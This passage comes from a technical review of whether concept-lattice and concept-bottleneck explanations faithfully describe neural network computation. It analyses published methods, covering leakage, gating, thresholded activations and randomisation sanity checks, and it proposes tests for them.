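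An exact check would count the predicted edges to concepts whose intent the document does not fully contain. Parakal and Kuznetsov's ten lattices have 4,916 concepts in total, so the 100 test documents require only 491,600 comparisons between sets of keywords. For some of these edges, the intent will contain all the document's keywords and others besides. Such an edge may describe the lattice correctly, because the concept is more specific than the document, but the concept still doesn't describe the document. For the others, the document and the intent will each have a keyword that the other lacks, and the edge is wrong. A tester should report both counts, along with how much of the winning class's score comes from these edges.

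Parakal and Kuznetsov did not report this count, although they acknowledge that the network cannot accurately predict the exact concept an edge should connect to. These errors may help the classifier. A program can determine by direct comparison which concepts a document contains, so a tester could replace the predicted edges with edges to those concepts and recompute the labels. If accuracy fell sharply, the classifier's success would depend on edges that its explanations misdescribe.

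The reported accuracy was 0.74, against 0.64 for the lazy classifier on the same 100 documents. Parakal and Kuznetsov describe this as a marked improvement across all classes, but the F1 score for Food fell from 0.95 to 0.75. Results for individual classes are very uncertain because each class has ten test documents, so one document changes recall by ten percentage points.

Their evidence about explanations comes from the summed contributions by which they rank the concepts:

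Q(c) = Σ E(d, c) / (f(c) + 1)

where the sum runs over the test documents d of that class. They list the concept with the highest Q for each class and call the keywords "intuitively logical". This is a judgement of plausibility, and it would be the same if the network had predicted the edges for unrelated reasons.

One of the listed concepts, {medical, wvnvms}, is not a plausible explanation. If "wvnvms" comes from a computer address, the network may have learned to recognise posts from one source, and this concept could be the most informative in the list. But its Q score of 5 does not show how many Medical documents contain the word. The score could come from edges to five documents if the concept has no counterexamples, or to all ten if it has one.

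Parakal and Kuznetsov also state that the listed keywords appear in at least half of the test documents, apparently in every class but one. The Q values follow the same pattern, with nine classes at 5 or more and Business at 3. Parakal and Kuznetsov may therefore have inferred from the predicted edges that the keywords were present. If so, they assumed that an edge means the document contains the keywords, which the exact check would test.

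### Concept whitening

Parakal's dissertation extends the document classifier to a second dataset, BBC Sport, and adds a design based on concept whitening. Concept whitening modifies one layer of a network during training so that each dimension of the layer lines up with a chosen concept. In Parakal's version, a neural network classifies graphs that represent the documents' meaning, and the concepts are graph patterns extracted automatically from the training documents.

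Parakal compared the F1 scores of these networks with and without concept whitening on both datasets. He also scored how well the dimensions align with the graph concepts, ran an ablation analysis, and compared the approach with another explanation-focused method. He concludes that concept whitening can preserve explainability without reducing predictive performance.

The F1 scores measure how much accuracy is lost to concept whitening. The alignment score is evidence that a dimension represents its concept, which the accuracy figures for the other lattice networks don't provide. But a dimension can align closely with a concept while the rest of the network gives it almost no weight. And if the layer has more dimensions than there are concepts, the network can bypass the concepts through the extra dimensions. A tester would therefore need to change the value along one concept's dimension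 and measure the effect on the label.

### A graph network with a branch outside the lattice

Kuznetsov and Zueva, in *Interpretable GNN with Stable Concepts as Neurons* (2026), combine a lattice with a graph neural network, which treats objects as nodes in a graph and updates each node by combining its values with those of its neighbours. One branch of their network connects objects with similar attributes, without using the lattice. The other connects objects according to parent–child relations between selected concepts. A final layer combines their results to predict the class.

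They select concepts by Δ-stability, the smallest number of objects one must remove from the extent before the remaining objects share a more specific description. In the example, {earth} has a Δ-stability of 1, because removing d3 leaves two documents that also share "orbit". Δ-stability describes the data, so a concept can be stable without the network using it.

Kuznetsov and Zueva state that the contribution of each stable concept "can be traced through the network activations". The network's structure gives two reasons to doubt this. The first branch bypasses everything derived from the lattice, and no unit in the published description represents a single concept, despite the paper's title. In the second branch, the concepts determine only which objects exchange information. If several concepts connect the same two objects, the activations do not show which concept was responsible.

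The exchange of information also means that some paths start at other objects. For example, if the graph connects d1 and d2, the word "launch" in d1 can influence the label of d2 even though d2 doesn't contain that word. An explanation that mentions only the attributes of d2 would then be incomplete.

The two branches' contributions can be separated if the final layer is linear until it converts scores into probabilities. Each class score is then the sum of a contribution from each branch and a constant. Suppose the lattice branch adds 1 to the score for Space and 2 to the score for Gardening, while the other branch adds 4 to Space and 1 to Gardening. With equal constants, Space wins by 5 to 3, although the lattice branch favours Gardening. An explanation of the Space label in terms of lattice concepts would then be based on the branch that counted against it.

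Kuznetsov and Zueva compared selecting concepts by Δ-stability with selecting the most frequent ones, and measured only accuracy and F1. On a dataset of zoo animals, the best accuracy was 0.87 with stable concepts and 0.80 with frequent ones. It was 0.95 and 0.83 on soybean diseases, and 0.83 and 0.82 on iris flowers. On the other four datasets, both methods selected the same concepts, so their results were the same.

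The larger differences are indirect evidence that the lattice branch affects the output, because the choice of concepts changes only that branch. They don't show how much the branch affects a particular decision. Training the network without the lattice branch would show how much accuracy depends on it. Reporting how much each of the two branches contributes to each class score would help explain individual labels.

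### Lattice levels at several depths of a network

A concept bottleneck model predicts a fixed list of attributes from the input, then predicts the class from those attributes alone. The prediction is p(q(x)), where q converts the input x into attribute values and p converts those values into a class. For example, q might assign "white body" and "orange legs" to a photograph, and p might then predict "duck" from those attributes. A user can overwrite an attribute value to see how the prediction changes.

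In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) introduce FoCA-CBM, an image classifier with attribute layers at several depths. They claim it learns meaningful, hierarchical concepts and allows more effective interventions. The objects in its formal context are classes of images, such as "cat" and "tiger", so a formal concept is a group of classes and the attributes they share. General concepts guide the earlier attribute layers, and specific ones guide the later layers.

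The attribute list for each layer is the union of all the intents at one level of the lattice. Each unit in these layers therefore stands for a single attribute rather than a formal concept such as ({cat, tiger}, {animal, vertebrate, feline}). The network also omits most levels of the lattice. The lattice for AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, has 64,315 concepts in 26 levels, but the models in the main results have only two attribute layers.

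The quality of the attributes also limits the explanations. Each class has one list of attributes, which applies to every image of that class whether or not the attributes are visible. For two of the three datasets, a language model generated the attributes, and the published list for "electric ray" includes both "fish" and "mammal". A unit can therefore match its training data perfectly and still describe an image incorrectly.

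#### The loss and the gate

During training, FoCA-CBM minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = α × (sum of attribute losses) + β × (sum of group losses) + class loss

The attribute loss penalises wrong attribute predictions at each attribute layer. The group loss penalises an earlier layer for rejecting classes in the image's group or accepting classes outside it. The group consists of all the classes that share a concept with the correct class at the relevant lattice level. For example, if "cat" occurs in the extents {dog, cat} and {cat, tiger}, the group for a photograph of a cat is {dog, cat, tiger}. The class loss penalises wrong final predictions.

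For a single attribute or group member, the loss is the binary cross-entropy

−[t × log(a) + (1 − t) × log(1 − a)]

where t is the correct answer (1 or 0) and a is the predicted probability. Vemuri and colleagues' printed formula differs from this, probably because of a misprint, since their text names binary cross-entropy. Their best settings for α and β were both 0.01.

Each attribute layer feeds a classifier that gives every class a score. The score from one layer then acts as a gate on the score from the next:

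gated score = score from this layer × σ(score from the previous layer)

The gate is meant to narrow the set of possible classes step by step, but it only scales down the score of a rejected class. Suppose the later layer gives Space a score of 4 and Gardening a score of 1, while the earlier layer gives Space −1 and Gardening 3. The gate converts the earlier layer's scores into multipliers of 0.27 and 0.95, so the final scores are 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 for Space and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 for Gardening. Space wins even though the earlier layer rejected it. Anyone who explains a prediction by saying that the earlier layer ruled out a class should therefore check the final scores.

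#### What bypasses the early attributes

In FoCA-CBM, the attribute layers branch off a standard image network, known as the backbone. The later attribute layer receives its input from the backbone, and the backbone does not pass through the earlier attribute layer. Information can therefore take either of two routes to the output:

- image → early part of the backbone → early attributes → early class scores → gate → output
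- image → whole backbone → later attributes → later class scores → output

Every route passes through at least one attribute layer, but a route can bypass the early, general attributes. Those attributes can influence the label only through the gate, and the later layer can predict the specific attributes without using them. The network may therefore not have recognised "animal" before "long red legs" and then "white stork", even if its attribute layers suggest that sequence.

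Vemuri and colleagues also tested a simpler version without this bypass. It places the attribute layers one after another behind the backbone, so information must pass through each one.

| Dataset | FoCA-CBM accuracy (%) | Accuracy with attribute layers in sequence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 91.88 | 88.36 |
| AwA2 | 92.13 | 88.26 |
| CIFAR100 | 79.47 | 82.41 |

Removing the bypass path reduced accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points on two datasets but increased it by about 3 points on the third. A developer may therefore be able to route every prediction through the general attributes without losing much accuracy. But the sequence of layers doesn't guarantee that each unit represents its attribute.

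Another experiment retrained the network without the gate, so the early attributes still affected training but were not used to compute the final label. Accuracy fell from 91.92 to 88.19 percent on ImageNet100 and from 79.7 to 77.19 percent on CIFAR100. On AwA2 it fell only from 92.20 to 91.85 percent, so on that dataset a network can classify almost as well with the early attributes disconnected.

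#### Evidence from interventions

The most direct evidence that the early attributes matter comes from Vemuri and colleagues' multi-level interventions. They took misclassified ImageNet100 images and used the class groups to find the layer where the classification went wrong. They then changed randomly chosen attributes at that layer and recomputed the rest of the prediction. Across four random sets of misclassified images, this corrected more errors than changing attributes only at the last attribute layer. In a further experiment on the whole test set, changing the general attributes produced the largest gain in accuracy per intervention.

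These results show that the early attributes can change the label through the gate. But the comparison on misclassified images favours these attributes, because it selects the layer by checking where the network lost the correct class, and the gate has most influence on a class that the early layer has wrongly rejected. For a correctly classified image, the gate may be almost fully open for several similar classes, so that only the later layer distinguishes between them. A tester could check this by changing the early attributes of correctly classified images, leaving the backbone's values unchanged and counting how many labels change.

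In an ablation test, Vemuri and colleagues also switched off 1 percent of the attributes and measured the loss of accuracy. Most of their other evidence concerns how closely the network groups images of the same class at each depth. FoCA-CBM formed purer and more compact groups than the ten models they compared it with. This result supports the claim that the network organises images gradually, but it does not show that the attributes named in an explanation produced the label.

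#### Whether the units represent their attributes

The reported attribute accuracy on ImageNet100 may also be lower than that of a model that always answered "absent". Each class has on average only 18 of the 700 attributes, so such a model would be right about 97 percent of the time. The model with the best class accuracy had an attribute accuracy of 88.48 percent. Raising α to 1 increased this to 95.21 percent but reduced class accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The comparison with 97 percent holds if the reported figures are simple shares of correct answers over all 700 attributes. A tester should therefore check how often the model correctly identifies attributes that are present, and how often it is right when it reports one.

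The results also depend on how the attribute layers and classifiers are trained. Joint training adjusts both together, so the class loss can change the attribute units. Sequential training fits the attribute layers first, then trains the classifiers on the attributes those layers predict. Independent training uses the correct attributes to train the classifiers instead. Accuracy on ImageNet100 was 91.88 percent with joint training, 86.69 percent with sequential and 77.54 percent with independent.

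Vemuri and colleagues attribute the differences to errors that accumulate across layers and to the loss of coordination between layers. Another possible reason is leakage, in which the attribute units carry information beyond the attributes they are said to represent. Joint training allows this because the units can pass on anything that helps predict the class. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

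## Concept lattices extracted from a trained network

Researchers also compute concept lattices as post-hoc explanations of networks that were not designed around a lattice. Some methods derive the lattice from the network's internal values, so it can describe the network's computation if converting those values to yes-or-no attributes preserves what the computation depends on. Other methods fit the lattice to the labels the network gives to a set of inputs, so it can describe only the network's behaviour.

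### Conceptual views of the last hidden layer

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, use the last hidden layer. They record each unit's activation for each input in one table and the weight connecting each unit to each class in another. They then choose a threshold, replace every number with one of two attributes, "above the threshold" or "not above it", and build the lattice from the resulting yes-or-no table.

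Suppose three units have these activations for the example documents.

| Document | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| d2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| d3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If we count only the "above" attributes, a threshold of 0.5 gives the same diamond of four concepts as the three words did. At a threshold of 0.65, d2 loses the "above" attribute for unit 2, and the lattice becomes a chain of three concepts. Neither lattice shows that unit 3 is more active for d3 than for d1, although the network uses the exact values.

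To measure what the tables preserve, Hirth and Hanika assigned each input to the class whose row of weights was closest to the input's row of activations. They then counted how often that class matched the network's own label. The figures below are for six of the 24 networks they tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Network | Activation function | Agreement before thresholding | Agreement after thresholding |
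|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| MobileNetV1 | ReLU | 0.575 | 0.036 |
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |

The high figures before thresholding are less impressive than they look. For a row of activations O, the network chooses the class c with the largest O·W_c + b_c, where W_c is the class's row of weights and b_c is a constant. The squared distance between the two rows is

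|O − W_c|² = |O|² − 2(O·W_c) + |W_c|²

Since |O|² is the same for every class, the closest class is the one with the largest O·W_c − ½|W_c|². This is the network's formula except for the constant in each class's score. An agreement of 0.999 therefore shows only that changing these constants rarely changes the label.

Thresholding removed most of the agreement for the ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero instead of any negative value, and Hirth and Hanika suggest that this makes the "not above" attributes hard to define usefully. Tanh units, whose values lie between −1 and 1, gave better results. On photographs of fruit, five tanh networks agreed with their thresholded tables on 96.4 to 99.7 percent of images. But one network's table had identical rows for a cherry and a plum, so no classifier could separate those two classes from the table alone.

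The closest-class rule and a decision tree that Hirth and Hanika also tested both use the tables directly, so none of these figures measures the lattice. The lattices for 16 units contained between 126,487 and 134,100 concepts. A person could read only a small selection of them, and the faithfulness of that selection would need a separate test.

The intents also consist of numbered units, which mean nothing to a reader. Hirth and Hanika therefore search for familiar properties that coincide with combinations of units. According to one resulting rule, a fruit is orange if three specific unit attributes are present. The rule's confidence is about 0.54, so it is wrong for nearly half the cases it covers.

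### Logic trees from the weights of a small network

*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) follows the network's arithmetic more closely. The method requires a network with one layer of ReLU units, a single output and a few attributes with values between 0 and 1. The network's inputs are minterms, each of which is a product of every attribute or its negation. For example, if two attributes have the values 0.8 and 0.1, the minterm "first and not second" is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. Since n attributes produce 2^n minterms, the method suits only small problems.

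Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive for a given input. Inputs that activate the same units form a cell, and within a cell the network multiplies each minterm by a fixed weight and adds the results. Schmitt calculates these weights exactly, rescales them, rounds them down to whole numbers and writes them in binary. This gives a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, indexed by cell, minterm and binary digit.

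Triadic concept analysis extends formal concept analysis to such tables. A triadic concept consists of a set of cells, a set of minterms and a set of digit positions such that the table has a 1 for every combination, and none of the sets can be enlarged. Schmitt's algorithm selects blocks of this kind until each 1 belongs to exactly one block. It then writes each block's minterms as a logic tree. The weighted sum of the trees for an input's cell equals the score of the network with rounded weights.

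In Schmitt's two-digit example, the weights −8, 3, 6 and 2 become 0, 3, 3 and 2, so the difference between 3 and 6 disappears. One object's score falls from 3.1 to 2.38, while the threshold rises from 2 to 2.36. His experiment used seven digits, which limits the error in each weight to 1/256 of the range of the weights. An input's minterms add up to 1, so the error in the score has the same limit. Rounding can therefore change a label only if the score is very close to the threshold.

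This limit is better evidence of faithfulness than Schmitt's accuracy comparison. His network predicted whether people would donate blood and was 74 percent accurate both before and after the conversion. These figures compare each version with the correct answers, and two classifiers with 74 percent accuracy can disagree on up to 52 percent of people if they are wrong about different people. Schmitt also kept only five cells, which contain 305 of the 356 people. A tester should count how often the two versions give the same label and report how many people the explanation covers.

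The complete set of trees is faithful within those cells, but a short selection may not be. Schmitt notes that four concepts are enough to approximate the network's accuracy, but by his own measure they account for only about 12 percent of the total contribution to the weights. They may predict donations almost as well as the network while omitting most of its calculation.

### Local lattices around one input

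A local lattice describes how a classifier treats variations of one input. López Rodríguez, de las Peñas Cabrera and Hernández Solano (2025) outline such a method in *Logical validation of neural networks*, a research plan with no experiments. They would make small changes to the input, record the network's label for each version, and find the implications that hold in the resulting table. The method uses none of the network's internal values, and it reduces the output to a label, so a narrow decision looks the same as a clear one.

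Their score is the share of these local implications that also hold in the training data. Suppose we apply the method to d1, deleting words in every possible way. The training data are again the three Space documents and the gardening article. The table shows a minimal set of implications for each of three classifiers from the earlier sections.

| Classifier | Local implications | Number that hold in the training data |
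|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule with threshold 5 | Space → earth; earth and orbit → Space; earth and launch → Space | 3 of 3 |
| Rule A ("earth") | Space → earth; earth → Space | 1 of 2 |
| Rule B ("orbit" or "launch") | orbit → Space; launch → Space | 2 of 2 |

All these implications correctly describe their classifiers. Rule A scores only 0.5 because the gardening article contradicts "earth implies Space", even though rule A does label that article Space. The score measures whether a classifier has learned rules that fit the data. That could help a developer find errors, but it does not measure faithfulness.

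To measure agreement, a tester would compare the local implications with the network's labels on new variations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls this local output fidelity. The result applies only to the neighbourhood from which the tester draws the variations. The variations need to be new because a document with 20 keywords has more than a million reduced versions, and a rule that holds for a few hundred of them may fail for the rest.

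### Why high agreement is not enough

Two classifiers can give the same labels but compute them differently, as rules A and B do on the three Space documents. Those two rules give different labels on some other documents, but some differences in computation never affect a label. The earlier network, for example, agrees with its lattice on every document but fails an intervention on one of its concept units.

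Agreement can also be high because both classifiers are accurate. If a network and a lattice classifier are each right 95 percent of the time, they must agree on at least 90 percent of inputs, even if the lattice's developer never had access to the network. Unequal class sizes can also raise agreement. If 90 percent of documents are not about space, a surrogate that always predicts "not Space" will agree with an accurate network most of the time. *Unifying VXAI* describes one remedy, calculating agreement separately for each class.

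The inputs on which the lattice and the network differ may be the important ones. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), simple linear surrogates closely matched neural networks' numerical predictions but were less accurate than the networks. Some were even less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data, so they had missed the part of the computation that made the network worth using.

Access to a network's internal values does not guarantee a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits within a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could match its internal values under intervention. If an extracted lattice passes a test, other lattices may therefore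 pass it too.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network. In the first test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to memorise them.

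When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, saliency maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, while maps based on plain gradients did change. They also showed that some saliency maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data. A map can therefore outline the right object without containing any information about the network.

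Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test is easy to misread. They proved that random noise scores very well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also explained that a faithful map may keep some of its structure when the later layers are randomised, because those layers cannot respond to parts of an image that the early layers ignore. Guided Backpropagation did badly on this test but better than several gradient methods when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the change in output.

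Whether an explanation passes the randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, with a label that depended on only one of them, and Guided Backpropagation passed. An explanation that stays the same after complete randomisation is still suspect, but a change is only weak evidence that it is faithful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating randomised networks as a statistical baseline, while calling this a low bar. For a concept lattice, the procedure could be as follows:

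1. Extract the lattice from the same trained network several times, to see how much it varies by chance.
2. Choose one number that supports the explanation, such as the confidence of the rule that identifies orange fruit.
3. Create 99 networks with the same architecture and random weights, and repeat the whole extraction on each, including the choice of threshold and the search for rules.
4. Count how many of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one. If none does, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1 in 100.

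Hirth and Hanika require every class to have a distinct row in the thresholded table. With 16 units, there are 65,536 possible rows. If each of the 131 fruit classes were given a random row, all the rows would be different about 88 percent of the time. Distinct rows are therefore little evidence that a network has learned anything about fruit.

A randomisation test needs to randomise the layers that the explanation describes. Changing only the output weights does not alter the activations of the last hidden layer, so a lattice built from those activations should stay the same. Randomisation also need not reduce the explanation's agreement with the network, because a good extraction method should reproduce a random network too.

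### Comparing with a lattice built without the network

Some implications in an extracted lattice, such as "orbit implies earth", may come from the data and not from the network. To identify them, the tester can build a second lattice from the same inputs and their correct labels, without using the network. Implications that appear in both lattices may be true of the network, but they are not evidence about it. The tester should also compare how well each lattice predicts the network's labels. If the extracted lattice does no better than the second one, extracting it has added nothing measurable.

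Sangroya, Anantaram and colleagues, in *Using Formal Concept Analysis to Explain Black Box Deep Learning Classification Models*, show why this comparison is necessary. They trained a neural network to predict diabetes, then built one lattice from the training records of people with diabetes and another from those of people without it. To find out which features mattered, they changed one feature at a time. But according to their published algorithm, they gave the changed records to the lattice classifier, not the network.

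Sangroya and colleagues' finding that blood pressure matters most for a diabetes result therefore describes the lattice classifier. The network classified 70 percent of test cases correctly and the lattice classifier 73 percent, but the researchers do not report how often the two agreed. To test the network, they would have to run the changed records through it.

### Checks that the explanation could fail

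Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah (2022), in *A Novel Approach to Explainable AI using Formal Concept Lattice*, claim that their lattice explanations pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. They fit the lattice to a model's labels. Their test model was a formula they had written themselves, which assigns class 1 if

−F0 + 2F1² − 3F2³ + 4F3⁴ > 0

and class 0 otherwise. Each feature is a whole number from −5 to 5. For one input, the explanation was that F2 = 4 and F3 = −2 lead to class 0. This is correct, because with those two values the total cannot exceed −73.

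Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah reversed every sign in the formula to "randomise" the parameters. This swaps the two classes for every input whose total is not zero. The new explanation had the same two features with the opposite class, and they counted this as a pass. But any method that printed the model's label beside a fixed list of features would also have passed. They did not run the label test, arguing that the first result covered it.

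These tests are weak evidence even for the paper's own method. They use one formula and one input, and none involved training a network. The journal published the paper five weeks after receiving it, which left little time for thorough review. The result confirms that the explanation depends on the model's outputs, which was already clear from how the lattice is constructed.

Their comparison with a decision tree is more useful, because the tree's steps are known. For one mammal, the tree checks only whether the animal produces milk. The lattice explanation also includes having no feathers, living in water, having a backbone, breathing and being the size of a cat. Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah defend such additions by arguing that these features imply the tree's features in the dataset.

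The lattice includes the rule that an animal that breathes is not a fish. The tree, however, labels any animal with fins and without milk or feathers as a fish, whether or not it breathes. An invented animal that breathes and has fins, but has no milk or feathers, therefore breaks the rule, although nothing in the dataset contradicts it.

A tester can find out whether a check can detect errors by adding one deliberately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes how a false statement about what an internal state does can go unpenalized if the rest of the text identifies the state well enough. Hirth and Hanika's agreement figures have a similar weakness. Swapping the words "orange" and "brown" in the rules that interpret the units would leave agreement unchanged, because the classifier behind those figures uses only the numbered units. Any test of the names would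 have to compare them with what the units respond to, using fruit that was not used to choose the names.

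## How other intrinsically interpretable models came to give unfaithful explanations

Because an extracted lattice needs so many checks, it may seem better to build a model that explains itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using such models in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. She writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the model on every input, it could replace the model. If it matches on only 90 percent of inputs, it is wrong on the rest.

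Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin prefers a list of three rules about age and past crimes, which she reports is as accurate as COMPAS.

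Her claim is correct for a list like this, because the printed rules are the whole program and "age" means the defendant's age. It is also correct for the scoring rule on the four concepts, as long as the explanation gives every term of the sum. But Rudin's spectrum of interpretable models also includes ones with only light constraints, and she helped design two kinds of image network, ProtoPNet and concept whitening. In such a network, only the last step is simple enough to read. Its inputs come from many layers of trained weights, and their names are claims about what those layers compute.

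*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for explanations of such models. Causal faithfulness requires that the named quantity takes part in the computation and that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing it. Semantic faithfulness requires that the name accurately describes what the quantity encodes, and that the named quantities account for enough of the output. If a unit named "sports" also encodes gender, an explanation can report exactly how much the unit added to the output and still mislead the reader. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which develops such models, so their results need independent confirmation, but the distinction is useful even without it.

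### Soft scores in concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) states that such a model's prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck", the layer of attribute units. In one example, a network looks for bone spurs and similar signs in an x-ray, then grades arthritis from those signs. The claim is true of how the network is connected, but each sign usually reaches the last step as a soft score, a number for the network's confidence, which can carry more information than a yes or no.

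Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by shrinking the bottleneck to a single unit. Using 36,369 knee x-rays, they trained a separate network for each of ten clinical signs and compared it with a predictor given the true value of the same sign. The table gives the typical error in the predicted arthritis grade.

| What the last step received | Error with one sign (range over the ten signs) | Error with all ten signs |
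|---|---|---|
| Score from a jointly trained unit | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Score from a unit trained first (sequential) | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| True value of the sign | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A unit that recognised its sign perfectly would reduce the error only as far as the sign's true value does. The jointly trained units reduced it much further, so they must have passed on other information about the grade. One unit did almost as well as ten. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training, which fits the last step to the true attributes, may be the only method that works as intended.

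In their results, sequential training had an error equal to or lower than that of the true value for all ten signs, by up to 0.09, which suggests a smaller leak, though they considered the two about equally good. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how such a leak can happen. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained one unit for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Both statements are false for every remaining digit, so the true values would give 50 percent accuracy, but the scores gave 69 percent. A unit's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it varies with the shape of the digit even when the answer is always no.

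Leakage is worse if the list of attributes is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the network had units for only two of them. Those two facts settle the label when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the label depends on the third fact, and a guess is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy from the two facts alone is 75 percent. Jointly trained networks exceeded 90 percent because the two units also encoded part of the third fact. Adding a spare unit for the missing fact did not solve the problem, because the spare unit did not consistently learn that fact and the named units still carried information about each other.

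The same thing can happen to a unit that stands for {earth, orbit}.

| Document | Label | Contains "earth" and "orbit"? | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | Space | yes | 0.99 |
| d2 | Space | yes | 0.99 |
| d3 | Space | no | 0.20 |
| gardening article | not Space | no | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit separates the documents that contain both words from those that don't. But a later layer with a threshold of 0.15 can get all four labels right from this unit alone. It would label d3 as Space because of the {earth, orbit} unit, although d3 does not contain "orbit".

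### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Their concepts-task leakage score compares what a unit's activation ĉ reveals about the label y with what the true attribute c reveals:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

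H(y) is the entropy of the label, the number of bits needed to remove all uncertainty about it. In the table above, three of the four documents are labelled Space, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true attribute provides 0.31 bits, because it determines the label for d1 and d2 but not for the other two. The activation provides all 0.81 bits, so the score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. Four documents are enough only to illustrate the calculation. On real data, the activations rarely repeat, so Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring values. A second score, for interconcept leakage, measures how much more information the units provide about each other than the true attributes do.

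To show that accuracy does not detect leakage, they chose pairs of models with almost identical accuracy. They replaced every predicted attribute with its true value. The last column shows how far label accuracy then fell below that of a last step trained on the true attributes.

| Dataset | Model | Attribute accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | less leakage | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
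| TabularToy | more leakage | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | less leakage | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | more leakage | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | less leakage | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | more leakage | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models recognised essentially every attribute and label. But when one of them received the correct attributes as zeros and ones instead of scores, its accuracy was 67 percentage points below the reference, because its last step depended on the exact values of the scores.

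Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did worse. It also gave clearly positive values for hard models, which pass on only zeros and ones and whose last step learns from the true attributes. These models cannot leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition, and the scores Parisini and colleagues propose were close to zero for them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another information-based measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and find that its stability depends on the classifier that estimates it. Anyone who reports a leakage score should therefore also report the estimator and, ideally, the score of a hard model on the same data.

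Parisini and colleagues also found that removing attributes increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and that using a linear last step for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9. Giving the attribute loss more weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

Replacing predicted attributes with true ones can also fail to reveal leakage. A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the input for each attribute, one for "present" and one for "absent". During training, the program sometimes selects the vector that matches the true attribute. The model can then learn to store more information about the label in whichever vector is correct. When a user later corrects an attribute, the prediction improves partly because the selected vector contains this information. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this on two of five datasets. They conclude that a poor response to corrections proves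 leakage, but that leakage can also be present when the response is good.

### Repairs, and a defence of leakage

The simplest repair is to use a hard model, which rounds each attribute score to zero or one. This may reduce accuracy, and it does not guarantee a meaningful explanation. Mahinpei and colleagues created attributes by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images. With 100 such attributes, a network distinguished odd digits from even ones with 78 percent accuracy using the rounded scores and 92 percent using the soft scores. Rounding removed much of the extra information, but a long list of meaningless attributes was still fairly predictive, so an explanation that cited them could be faithful but uninformative.

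In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that the standard training objective rewards a unit for predicting its attribute but does not stop it from encoding other information. They keep the soft representation and add a training penalty on any information a unit encodes beyond its attribute.

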